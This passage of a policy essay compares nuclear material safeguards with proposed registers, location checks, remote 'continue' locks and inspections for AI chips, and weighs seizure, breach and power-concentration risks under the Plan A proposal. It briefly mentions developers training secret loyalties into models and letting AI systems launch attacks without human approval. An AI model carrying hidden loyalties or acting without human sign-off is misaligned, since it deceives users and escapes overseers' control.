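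Accounts also cover only what a government has declared. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, so in the 1990s the IAEA added environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe walls and equipment with cotton cloths, and a laboratory checks the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium that weigh far less than a billionth of a gram. The laboratory can tell from the particles how enriched the uranium was, and they can stay in a building for years. In 2003, samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran said the uranium had come in on imported second-hand centrifuge parts, and the IAEA later found that most of the evidence fitted this explanation.

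### A 1% error in eight tonnes of plutonium

Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects a measurement error of around 1% at such plants. A 1% error on 8 tonnes is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

The amount that could disappear without setting off an alarm is larger still. Suppose 80 kilograms is one standard deviation of the yearly error. If inspectors accept a false alarm one year in 20, they have to set the alarm at about 1.65 standard deviations. For a real loss to exceed that level 95% of the time, it has to be another 1.65 standard deviations larger:

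detectable loss = 3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities

Balancing the accounts every month makes a sudden loss easier to detect. A month's output is about 670 kilograms, so a 1% measurement error is less than 7 kilograms, and a sudden loss of 22 kilograms would probably be noticed. But an instrument that reads slightly high in January probably does so in February too, and such errors add up over a year.

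In 2003, for example, the Japanese government reported a cumulative shortfall of 206 kilograms of plutonium at its older and smaller plant at Tokai, about 3% of what the plant had separated in 25 years. Officials later attributed most of it to waste and radioactive decay and reduced the unexplained part to 59 kilograms, which is still seven significant quantities. Nobody has produced evidence of theft, but the accounts alone could not rule it out, which is why inspectors at such plants also rely on cameras, seals and sensors in the tanks.

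This difficulty affects plants that handle loose material. At an ordinary power station, fuel arrives in sealed, individually numbered assemblies, and inspectors mostly count them. Chips resemble fuel assemblies in this respect.

### Counting whole chips

The nuclear formula also works for chips, except that every term is a whole number. A data centre that started the year with 100,000 chips, received 20,000 and scrapped 1,000 should have 119,000. If inspectors find 118,990, either ten chips are missing or someone made a clerical error. The gap cannot come from instrument error, and the uncertainty does not grow with the size of the site.

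Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the declared chips at a site are missing or fake, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The same 300 checks are enough whether the site has 50,000 chips or a million.

A register of AI chips would begin at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows each new chip through fabrication, testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. They think it would work today because so few companies can perform these steps and governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

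Chips are most like a loose material before they are packaged. One silicon wafer holds around 60 large processors, some of which are defective, so inspectors would need to know the failure rate and see the rejects destroyed. Estimates made from outside the factory are much less reliable. Two prominent estimates of Huawei's 2025 AI chip output differ by 50%.

Each chip needs an identity that is hard to forge. A printed serial number is weak identification, so a better register would use a cryptographic key stored inside the chip, which recent Nvidia data-centre processors already have. Inspectors would have to check in person any older chips that lack such a key.

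Counts also have to use the same unit. CSIS projected 4.6 million AI chips in China at the end of 2025, about four times the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten's data attribute to Chinese owners. The difference is probably mostly because the second figure is in H100-equivalents. A treaty register would have to record each chip's model as well as the total number of chips.

Inspectors inside a data centre can check its declaration in several ways. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that they work alongside the staff, question employees, examine the hardware by hand and use AI agents to search company records. They can also check the electricity bill. If a site declares 10,000 H100s but draws 15 megawatts, rather than about 10, its operator would have to explain the difference.

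### Finding a chip that has moved

Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so detectors at ports and borders can pick up some shipments, although highly enriched uranium emits little radiation and is hard to detect through shielding. On a scanner, a crate of AI chips looks like any other crate of electronics. Inspectors who swab an old enrichment hall may still find particles of uranium, but they cannot tell from an empty room which chips used to run there.

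Unlike uranium, a chip can respond to a remote location check. A trusted server sends a signal, and the chip returns a reply signed with its own key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because ordinary network delays can cause it.

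The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports location checks for AI chips, says the checks would confirm only a chip's approximate region. They would not reveal what the chip was computing or let anyone switch it off. A check could show that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia was no longer near Malaysia, but inspectors could not use it to find the building the chip was in. If a chip stopped replying, inspectors would still know which owner to visit.

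### Searching for hidden data centres

Hidden chips are easier to find when many of them run together, because they use a lot of power and give off heat. The cooling equipment is usually the best clue from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs a large cooling plant, typically with cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have cooling towers. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but there seems to be a sound physical reason why smaller sites are harder to spot. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles a hospital's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a shipping container.

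Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too. The United States alone had 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Getting electricity records also requires the cooperation of a country's power companies, while aircraft need access to its airspace and satellites need no permission.

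These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would need about four years to repeat the largest known training runs of 2025, and one with 100,000 would need about five months. The larger site would therefore seriously breach almost any proposed agreement.

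The 2025 draft agreement sets its limit at 16 H100s, but satellites reliably detect only sites about 600 times larger, so enforcement would have to rely on sales records and people. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement. Their main methods for finding undeclared sites are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, though they caution that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Sensors attached to chips cannot help with unknown sites.

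Public information currently reveals the location of only a small share of the world's AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected data on more than 500 large systems and estimated that they made up 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI later identified sites with about 15% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and could trace 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could account for much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A government that could demand records from manufacturers would start with much better information than these researchers had.

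### Smuggled chips and the size of the task

The IAEA applies safeguards at about 1,300 facilities and other locations, which hold more than 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material. It conducts around 3,000 inspections a year on a safeguards budget of roughly €150 million, or about €115,000 per location.

The number of large data centres is comparable to the number of nuclear sites the IAEA inspects. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. These figures date from 2023, include data centres without AI chips and probably miss some in China. At the IAEA's average cost per site, inspecting 1,325 sites would cost about €150 million a year and inspecting 30,000 would cost about €3.5 billion. Permanent inspectors would cost more, but €3.5 billion is less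 than 1% of the roughly $1 trillion that companies were expected to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, while nuclear material under safeguards grows by a few per cent a year. A complete count of chips finished in January would be badly out of date by December unless the factories reported every new chip.

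Recorded leaks of bomb material are small. Governments have reported more than 4,000 incidents to the IAEA's trafficking database since 1993, most involving radioactive sources or contaminated scrap. About 350 had a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use, and very few of those involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium. One of the largest seizures, in Prague in 1994, recovered 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about a tenth of a significant quantity.

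Chips are smuggled on a far larger scale than nuclear material. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS extrapolated from known cases. If most of the chips were about as powerful as an H100, 140,000 would be roughly 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2024. Smuggled chips may have supplied between 1% and 30% of the inference capacity that China acquired that year, with a median of 6%.

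Evidence from later years suggests that smuggling continued, but it doesn't give a reliable total. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in three months of 2025. At the prices it gives for 2024, that is at least 20,000 to 28,000 chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to show that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China. One importer in that research, already under American scrutiny, is linked to a value of $4.6 billion, but this is not an estimate of all smuggling.

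| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | More than 200,000 significant quantities under safeguards | About 50 million H100-equivalents |
| Places to inspect | About 1,300 | Up to 1,325 large data centres, or up to 30,000 with smaller ones |
| Error in a careful count | About 1% a year at a large reprocessing plant | None in principle for whole chips |
| Trace left after removal | Particles that can last for years | None |
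| Known or estimated leakage | Seizures of grams to a few kilograms | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024 (CNAS) |

The last row exaggerates the difference. The nuclear figures cover only detected material, while the CNAS estimate also includes undetected chips. The two systems also have different aims. American export controls try to keep chips away from a country that never agreed to the controls, with no international register and no inspectors at the destination. The smuggling figures therefore show how badly chips leak without a system of accounts, but they are a poor forecast of leakage under a treaty that China had signed. They also show that a large illegal market can exist for goods that only a few companies make, so factory records alone may not be enough.

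### The American rules of January 2026

In January 2026, the United States adopted some tracking requirements as part of a policy of selling certain advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese companies could legally buy.

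*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists five duties for chipmakers. They must:

- identify their customers as thoroughly as a bank does
- show that those customers identify their own customers in the same way
- certify that customers have promised not to disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the US government
- certify the physical security of the places where the customers' customers keep the chips
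- have an independent laboratory confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported

The essay describes these rules as a substantial part of what Plan A would require. They create a paper trail from the manufacturer to the buyer and on to the buyer's customers. Compared with nuclear safeguards, though, they resemble the initial declaration without the yearly stocktaking. None of the five duties requires an inspector to count the chips later, and most rely on what companies certify about one another. The rules also apply to legal sales, so they can do little about chips that reach China outside the licensing system.

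Plan A would go further by requiring chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips to register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell a chip. China and the United States would also send auditors to each other's sites.

### Plan A's missing 1.5%

In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project expects that the two governments could track down about 98.5% of existing chips under these rules. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Epoch AI could link only 78% of chips to an owner, but it had no power to demand records and was not trying to count every chip.

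The remaining 1.5% of today's stock would be about 750,000 H100-equivalents, a little under half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Anyone who managed to run them as one cluster could repeat the largest training runs of 2025 in about 19 days. The chips would draw around 750 megawatts, so they would probably have to be spread over many sites.

Plan A's more detailed estimate gives an 80% chance that China, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. The 1.5% figure is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the plan's range. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the time of the deal in 2029, and the median diversion would be 1.5 million of them.

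The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on the number of chips, but also on how quickly the secret project improves its algorithms and how much it learns from everyone else's research, both of which are far less certain.

Critics have also questioned the count. One objection is that China and the United States may each have good reason to distrust the other's production records, so neither can be sure what the other's total should be. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this problem open, since they do not examine how the two countries would check each other's enforcement. They also warn that if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, an agreement would monitor only the compute its members choose to disclose.

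Another criticism is that someone must still decide whether 5,000 missing chips are a clerical error or the beginning of a secret project, and that person may be under great pressure to choose the convenient answer. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with material unaccounted for, as the years of argument over Iran's uranium particles showed. The problem is smaller for chips because they are counted whole, so measurement error can't explain a discrepancy.

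### Scattered chips, phones and laptops

A register of AI chips would miss any training done on other hardware. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which is several hundred million devices. That is too many to use in secret, but no inspectorate could keep a register of phones and computers, because manufacturers sell well over a billion a year.

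The estimate is based on current methods. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and the gains carried over to small devices, the share of devices needed to match today's models would fall to around 1% or less after two years. Secretly enlisting tens of millions of devices would still be hard, but malicious software has infected millions of computers before.

Linking data centres in different places is a more immediate way around a limit on the size of any one site. The largest such training run so far used AI chips that a register would cover. It used about 0.1% of the compute of a leading model, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP when compared with the largest runs of 2025. That is far too little to produce a leading model, but it is 50 times the level at which the 2025 draft agreement would require inspectors and half the level at which it would ban training. Whether scattered training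 already matters therefore depends on how strict the agreement is.

Some AI hardware would probably remain outside any inspection system. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) considers many kinds of international agreement on AI verifiable, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. An army may let foreign inspectors count the chips in a data centre, but is much less likely to let them open its drones.

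## What happens when a state breaks the arrangement

A government can seize uranium or chips on its territory even if an international body holds legal title to them. The 1946 board accepted that this could happen to the plants of the authority it proposed, and relied on other nations having time to respond. How much time they have depends on what the government can do with what it has seized, and they may not respond even if they have enough.

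### Two governments that shut out the inspectors

Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon. About 8,000 spent fuel rods lay in a pond there under IAEA seals and cameras. The rods contained roughly 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, or three to four significant quantities. In December 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. In October 2003 it said it had finished extracting the plutonium, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb.

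Other governments learned of North Korea's breach within days and had almost four years to respond before its nuclear test. The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. A war could have devastated Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery, and China opposed heavy pressure. North Korea owned the plutonium, but international ownership would have made little difference, because the fuel rods containing it would still have been in a North Korean pond.

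In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged most of its enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). When the bombing began, Iran had more than 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) equates to more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA cannot establish how much of this enriched uranium there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

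Iran declared a further enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

In March, the IAEA (2026) referred to a new round of military strikes. By June, Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining the entrances around its stockpile, according to a CNN report cited in *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026). This makes the uranium harder for others to remove or destroy, and could help Iran claim that it cannot reach it either. In September, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, considers action there unlikely because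 Russia and China have vetoes. Iranian lawmakers have responded with a bill to leave the NPT, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (Press TV, 2026). In mid-November, the stockpile remained unverified and four Western powers were still demanding access to it, according to *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News, 2026).

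The bombs wrecked Iran's centrifuges but left its enriched uranium unaccounted for. A data centre is much more like the centrifuges. It is large, it cannot move quickly, and its chips would not survive an explosion, although a copy of the model they trained might.

### Breakout time

Breakout time measures only how long a state needs to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, and building the bomb takes longer. In late 2024, Iran could have enriched that much uranium in two weeks or less, but would probably have needed several months to more than a year to make a warhead and fit it to a missile, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*.

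The enrichment step depends on how much work remains and how fast the plant can do it:

breakout time = separative work still needed ÷ separative work the plant does per year

Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium, but only about 60 SWU from uranium already enriched to 60%, if the plant discards the leftover uranium at 20% enrichment. A hall of 200 centrifuges that each do five SWU a year would need five years to do this from natural uranium and about three weeks from 60% uranium. This is why other governments worry so much about Iran's missing 60% uranium, and why a small undeclared plant could matter.

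### A seized data centre

Suppose a government seizes a data centre with 100,000 H100s on its own territory. Running the chips takes about 100 megawatts. The government controls the local grid, so it can keep the power on, but a rival can cut the supply by destroying a substation, and large transformers can take years to replace.

Ordinary technicians can keep the site running, and the government can probably hire them or compel them to stay. People who have managed a training run on this scale are much rarer, and a country that only hosts foreign data centres may have none. At the rate of faults in Meta's Llama 3 run, a run on 100,000 chips would have about 47 unexpected interruptions a day, or one every half hour. After each one, engineers would have to find the fault and restart from a saved copy of the model. Without deliveries of spare parts, they would have to strip some machines to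 repair others, which might be tolerable for a few months.

Software is a smaller obstacle. The previous operator may have encrypted its own code and models, but good training software is free, and open-weight models offer a starting point. The government then has to wait for the chips to do the work. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, these are the times needed to repeat the largest known training runs of 2025, not counting the weeks or months it may take to get started:

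| H100s seized | Time to complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years |
| 40,000 | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 5 months |
| 250,000 | 2 months |
| 1,000,000 | 2 weeks |

To guarantee the year's delay that the 1946 board wanted, a custodian could put no more than about 40,000 H100s in any one country. The world has the equivalent of about 50 million H100s, so this limit would require some 1,250 countries. There are fewer than 200, and if they shared the chips equally, each would have about 250,000 and the delay could be as short as two months. Better algorithms would shorten these times further.

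If the government can copy the weights stored at the site, or is content with an open-weight model, it can start using the chips within days. Training a new model would take longer. There is no agreed point at which the government would have the equivalent of a bomb.

### Stopping chips from abroad

A chip could contain a lock that stops it from doing dangerous computations, but nobody can switch off plutonium. The United States fits many of its nuclear weapons with locks that open only with a code, but somebody who took one of these weapons apart would still have the plutonium.

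In one design, a chip stops unless it regularly receives a new "continue" message. An outside party signs each message with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature. Each message has to name a particular chip and an expiry time, or the holder could reuse an old one. The outside party therefore doesn't need to reach a seized chip to stop it, and cutting the data centre's network cable only makes the chip stop sooner.

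If each message lets the chips run for a week, 100,000 seized H100s can do about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP before they stop, which is 24 times the level at which the 2025 draft agreement would ban training. If each message lets them run for an hour, they can do about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. But with hourly messages, a short network failure could shut down a hospital's software.

A government that holds chips for years can also study the lock and might find a way around it. It might also steal the signing key or build a secret bypass into chips its own companies make. Most chips now in use were not designed for such a lock, so a custodian would have to retrofit or replace them.

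Cutting off replacement chips is a slower sanction, which takes effect as the seized chips age. Plan A would put the supply of new chips under joint American and Chinese control, which *Introducing Plan A* describes as easy because only a few companies can design them. A cutoff works best against a country with no chip industry. It would do much less harm to the United States, or to China if its companies learn to make advanced chips in volume.

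Stopping chips also hurts ordinary users. A bank or hospital that relies on a data centre loses that service as soon as the chips stop, whereas a nuclear power station cut off from new fuel can usually run until its next refuelling, which may be a year or more away. The speed makes the sanction powerful, but it also gives governments a reason to hesitate before imposing it, especially if the other side can do the same in return.

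### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A tries to use a host country's power as a safeguard. According to Friedman, it gives the deal a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, which is a good reason to plan for a breach.

A breach would be especially dangerous because Plan A slows algorithms while the number of chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by a research group, compares the extra chips to fuel stacked up beside a fire. The fire is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. Under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make the explosion about five times faster:

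- By 2033 there would have been two tenfold increases, so it would be 5² = 25 times faster.
- By 2040 there would have been four, so it would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster.

An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

The proposed remedy is to ensure that chips built after the deal do not outlast it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the proposal, explains the scheme in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026. American chips would need "continue" messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. The United States would also build its new data centres in a country near China, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country near the United States, such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side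 could send troops to seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects that staff would destroy the chips first to prevent their capture, which would serve the purpose equally well.

The two methods back each other up, since hacking the electronic lock would not change a building's location. The location also matters because a missile strike on data centres near Washington could start a world war, and Kokotajlo thinks an attack on sites in a third country would be less likely to do so. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the scheme a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the idea that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI.

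Canada and Mongolia would gain the same power over the chips as any host. Kokotajlo presents this as an attraction, since a country with no AI industry might accept the data centres in return for influence or even part ownership. If either refused, he would look for another country. He admits that negotiations could fail to settle who gets to destroy what.

### Would anyone press the button?

Friedman objects that exposed data centres encourage pre-emption. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because submarines and other forces can survive a first strike and retaliate. An exposed data centre can't survive such a strike, so in a crisis its owner may feel pressure to use it before losing it. A false alarm could also lead to seizure, sabotage or rapid destruction.

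The comparison with submarines is only partly right. If the United States destroyed China's data centres in Canada, China could still retaliate without those chips by withholding its messages and sending troops into Mongolia. But a country could gain by striking first if it had secretly disabled its locks or could defend its sites. Forethought warns that a country preparing to break the deal might do both, and suggests banning countries from stationing forces near their own data centres.

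*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the problem of knowing when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that its rival has radar. Nothing comparable would detect dangerous AI progress. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree, and a country that expected the experts to argue for weeks might risk breaking the arrangement.

Kokotajlo's answer is to have data centres that do frontier research publish logs of their work as it happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments could spot a dangerous experiment almost immediately. This would reduce delay more than disagreement, because everyone could read the same log and still differ about how dangerous the experiment is. He largely concedes this. His greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous, a problem he thinks any plan to build superintelligence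 has. He thinks people who find this risk unacceptable should support Plan S, which would shut down AI development.

The same critic fears that governments would use the power to destroy chips in disputes unrelated to AI safety. China might calculate that its economy depends less on chips than America's does and that it would gain if both sides lost them. It might also worry that an erratic American president would destroy them for no good reason.

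80,000 Hours raised a related worry with Kokotajlo, who replied that the loss to both sides is deliberate. A country that destroys its rival's chips has to expect to lose its own, so it would attack only to stop something worse. In a trade dispute, or over a moderately alarming experiment, it would use tariffs and other ordinary pressure. This is a good answer if both sides would lose about as much. By Forethought's figures, though, China in particular would have a reason to hold back. Each country would keep some older chips in protected storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal, so mutual destruction in 2040 would reduce China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth of it.

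The heavy losses create a more serious problem, though, because they also protect a country that breaks the deal. The victim is supposed to punish the offender by attacking the data centres, but the threat of retaliation discourages it from doing so, just as it discourages a nuclear attack. Forethought adds that the offender could rebuild from its chip factories and robots, so the victim would have to destroy those too, and lose its own. By then, chip factories and robots might make up most of the economy. Forethought considers letting AI systems launch the attack without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it would give AI an extraordinary power under a plan meant to keep AI under control.

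Kokotajlo accepts that a country might call the others' bluff. He describes a future American president who believes superintelligence has become safe and goes ahead, while other governments are unsure but unwilling to wreck their economies. He argues this would still be better than the present race, since the world would have had several more years to prepare and the others would have held back only because the danger seemed tolerable. The second reason is weak, because a government that thought the danger was great might still hold back for fear of the immediate loss.

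He is sympathetic to Forethought's alternative, which is to ban new data centres and let algorithms improve slowly. Governments would then have much less to destroy after a breach, and a country that wanted to race would first need years to build them. His main reservation is that governments can destroy chips but can't undo algorithmic progress, because researchers would still know the algorithms.

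### Which is easier to defend

Seized chips are easier to deal with than seized uranium if the government that took them still has to train its model, cannot make its own chips and faces rivals who are willing to act. The rivals would have weeks or months before training finished, depending on the number of chips. They could withhold continue messages, cut the power or bomb the building, and they could see whether a strike had worked. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium would fit in a lorry, and its location is still uncertain after two rounds of strikes.

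Compute loses its advantage over uranium once the government has a dangerous model. The government can send the weights abroad in minutes, and destroying the data centre then limits how many copies it can run but doesn't eliminate the model. Uranium is then easier to defend against, because a state with enough material for one bomb cannot copy that material to make a hundred.

A very fast intelligence explosion would also remove the advantage, since even a few days' hesitation could be too long. Kokotajlo replies that anyone who expects such speed should fear the present situation even more, because the largest developers now have far more chips than any secret project would. That is a reason to want an agreement, but it does not make the agreement easier to enforce once a state has broken it.

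The consequences also depend largely on which state breaks the arrangement. Other countries could probably stop a small state that seized foreign chips, if they chose to. The United States and China have most of the chips or the means to make more, and both have nuclear weapons, so an international owner could do little if either seized its chips. The owner would have to rely on the other country to respond, just as the 1946 authority would have relied on other states.

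## The power an owner of the world's AI chips would hold

An international owner could also misuse its property, and chips would give it far more power to misuse than uranium would. Stored highly enriched uranium does nothing until someone uses it in a bomb or a reactor. Its owner could threaten to build bombs, which is a terrible but limited power, because destroying cities is not enough to govern them. The owner could also refuse to sell reactor fuel, but nuclear power stations generate only about 9% of the world's electricity, and most could run for months on the fuel they already have.

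AI chips are working machines, so their owner could run the most capable models for its own purposes, decide who else may run them, and see what people use them for. A body might hold only one of these powers, and each can be abused in a different way.

### Running the models

Many people expect the leading AI projects to be able to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. The number depends on how many chips they have. A commenter on *Additional Research for Plan A*, a list of open questions from the AI Futures Project, puts the computing power of a human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of an H100. By that measure, the world's 50 million H100-equivalents have the computing power of 50 million human brains, and they can run without sleep. About 4% of them would match the brains of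 the two million people in China's armed forces, the largest in the world. These comparisons are only a rough guide to scale, because estimates for the brain vary enormously and today's models don't work like one.

Rulers have always depended on soldiers who can refuse to fire, officials who can leak documents and workers who can strike. A ruler with enough AI would need far fewer of them. The essay *Extreme power concentration* argues that AI that reliably obeys its operators could therefore produce states that don't answer to their citizens and are more stable than any earlier dictatorship.

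Compute is already much more concentrated than income. No company earns even 1% of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours, but Google has about a quarter of the world's compute. If AI came to do much of the world's work, a body that owned all the chips would have a stronger position than any company or country today.

An owner could also influence people through the models they use. In its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, the AI Futures Project points out that nothing stops a developer from training secret loyalties into a model, and that a government could quietly order one to do so. The group thinks xAI and Google have occasionally done something like this, crudely enough for outsiders to notice. A model whose advice slightly favoured its owner's interests would be much harder to detect.

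### Deciding who gets compute

A power company that can't buy uranium can burn gas instead, but a hospital, newspaper or opposition party would have no such substitute if the best models ran only on chips that one body controlled. Sastry and colleagues warn that a central authority over compute would control an increasingly crucial economic and political resource. They expect powerful companies to try to capture such an authority, and they point to a long record of centralised power entrenching inequality and suppressing dissent.

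Abuse would be hard to prove, because the owner can always give a technical reason for refusing a request. Suppose a newspaper asks for compute to search a million leaked documents, and the owner refuses on safety grounds. The newspaper can't easily find out whether the owner would have given a friendlier newspaper the same answer. A company with a dangerous project can also blame political bias for a justified refusal. The AI Futures Project raises this problem itself, and asks how the public or a court could tell abuse from a justified refusal.

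Markets can remove some of this discretion. Plan A includes several cap-and-trade schemes, in which governments fix a total and companies buy and sell shares of it, so officials don't choose who gets them. An international owner could similarly auction leases, but it would still decide who may bid, how much compute to lease and how much to keep for itself.

An honest owner could also do harm. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the digital economy makes up 10% of American GDP, and they attribute much of its growth to people usually being able to compute without asking permission. An official who has to approve projects in advance will reject some good ones, and nobody will know what they would have achieved.

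### Reading what people ask

Whoever controls an AI chip can keep a copy of the questions, contracts and medical records that people send to it, because the chip normally needs this material in readable form to work on it. People who use electricity, by contrast, reveal nothing to the owner of the uranium used to generate it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this power one of its main objections to Plan A. It argues that the plan would let governments tap the optical cables in data centres and read the traffic as plain text. The plan also expects almost the whole economy to run on AI, so these taps would cover business decisions, engineering designs and election strategies. It compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer.

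Plan A does contain privacy rules. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* sorts inference into three groups:

- AI that does AI research runs inside special research data centres, under tight controls.
- AI that helps build robots or chipmaking equipment, or does research relevant to engineered pandemics, has to keep logs of its work.
- AI that does almost anything else, including most legal and medical work, may run with "zero data retention", which means that the operator stores none of the users' data. Only models behind the frontier qualify for the full version.

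Guards would carry the logs from the second group, and some from the third, to the research data centres for safety researchers to study.

The critic argues that these rules protect very little. By the critic's account, Plan A caps consumer inference with full zero data retention at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a probabilistic version, in which operators would presumably keep some randomly chosen conversations, and a further 100 billion would have no such protection. Full privacy would then cover about one millionth of the total, and the partial version about 0.1%.

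The fully private share might serve more people than that fraction suggests. The 100 billion figure is 2,000 times today's stock, so the caps would apply much later, when algorithms are better. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 100,000 chips could do all of OpenAI's late-2025 inference by the end of 2027. Hundreds of millions of people might therefore have full privacy with an old model, but much less with the models that mattered by then.

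The critic adds that the plan has elaborate mechanisms to stop the United States or China from leaving the deal, but almost none to make either country keep its privacy promises. A government could drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the deal.

One participant in the discussion that followed thought Plan A was no worse than the present, since the American government could already spy on conversations with AI models on large commercial servers. Another replied that the government now has to ask a company for its records and give a good reason, whereas a tap would give it the data directly. Companies can also avoid such spying now by running open-weight models on their own servers, but Plan A would ban new open-weight models. The critic compares these models to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it, because they can switch to it if they need to and because those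 who already use it don't stand out.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work without the ban and with a much larger private share. That would answer much of the objection, though another participant feared that terrorists would use new open-weight models to engineer pandemics.

### Permanent rule or ordinary regulation

The export-control adviser who found no way to single out risky uses of chips also fears that strict controls on such an important resource would give great power to whoever ran them. The adviser sees a substantial risk that this would create a permanent authoritarian society, especially while democracies are weakening and politicians have more opportunity to lock in their own power. Such a future might contain so much suffering that it would be worse than no future at all. The adviser thinks drastic controls probably create more risk than they remove.

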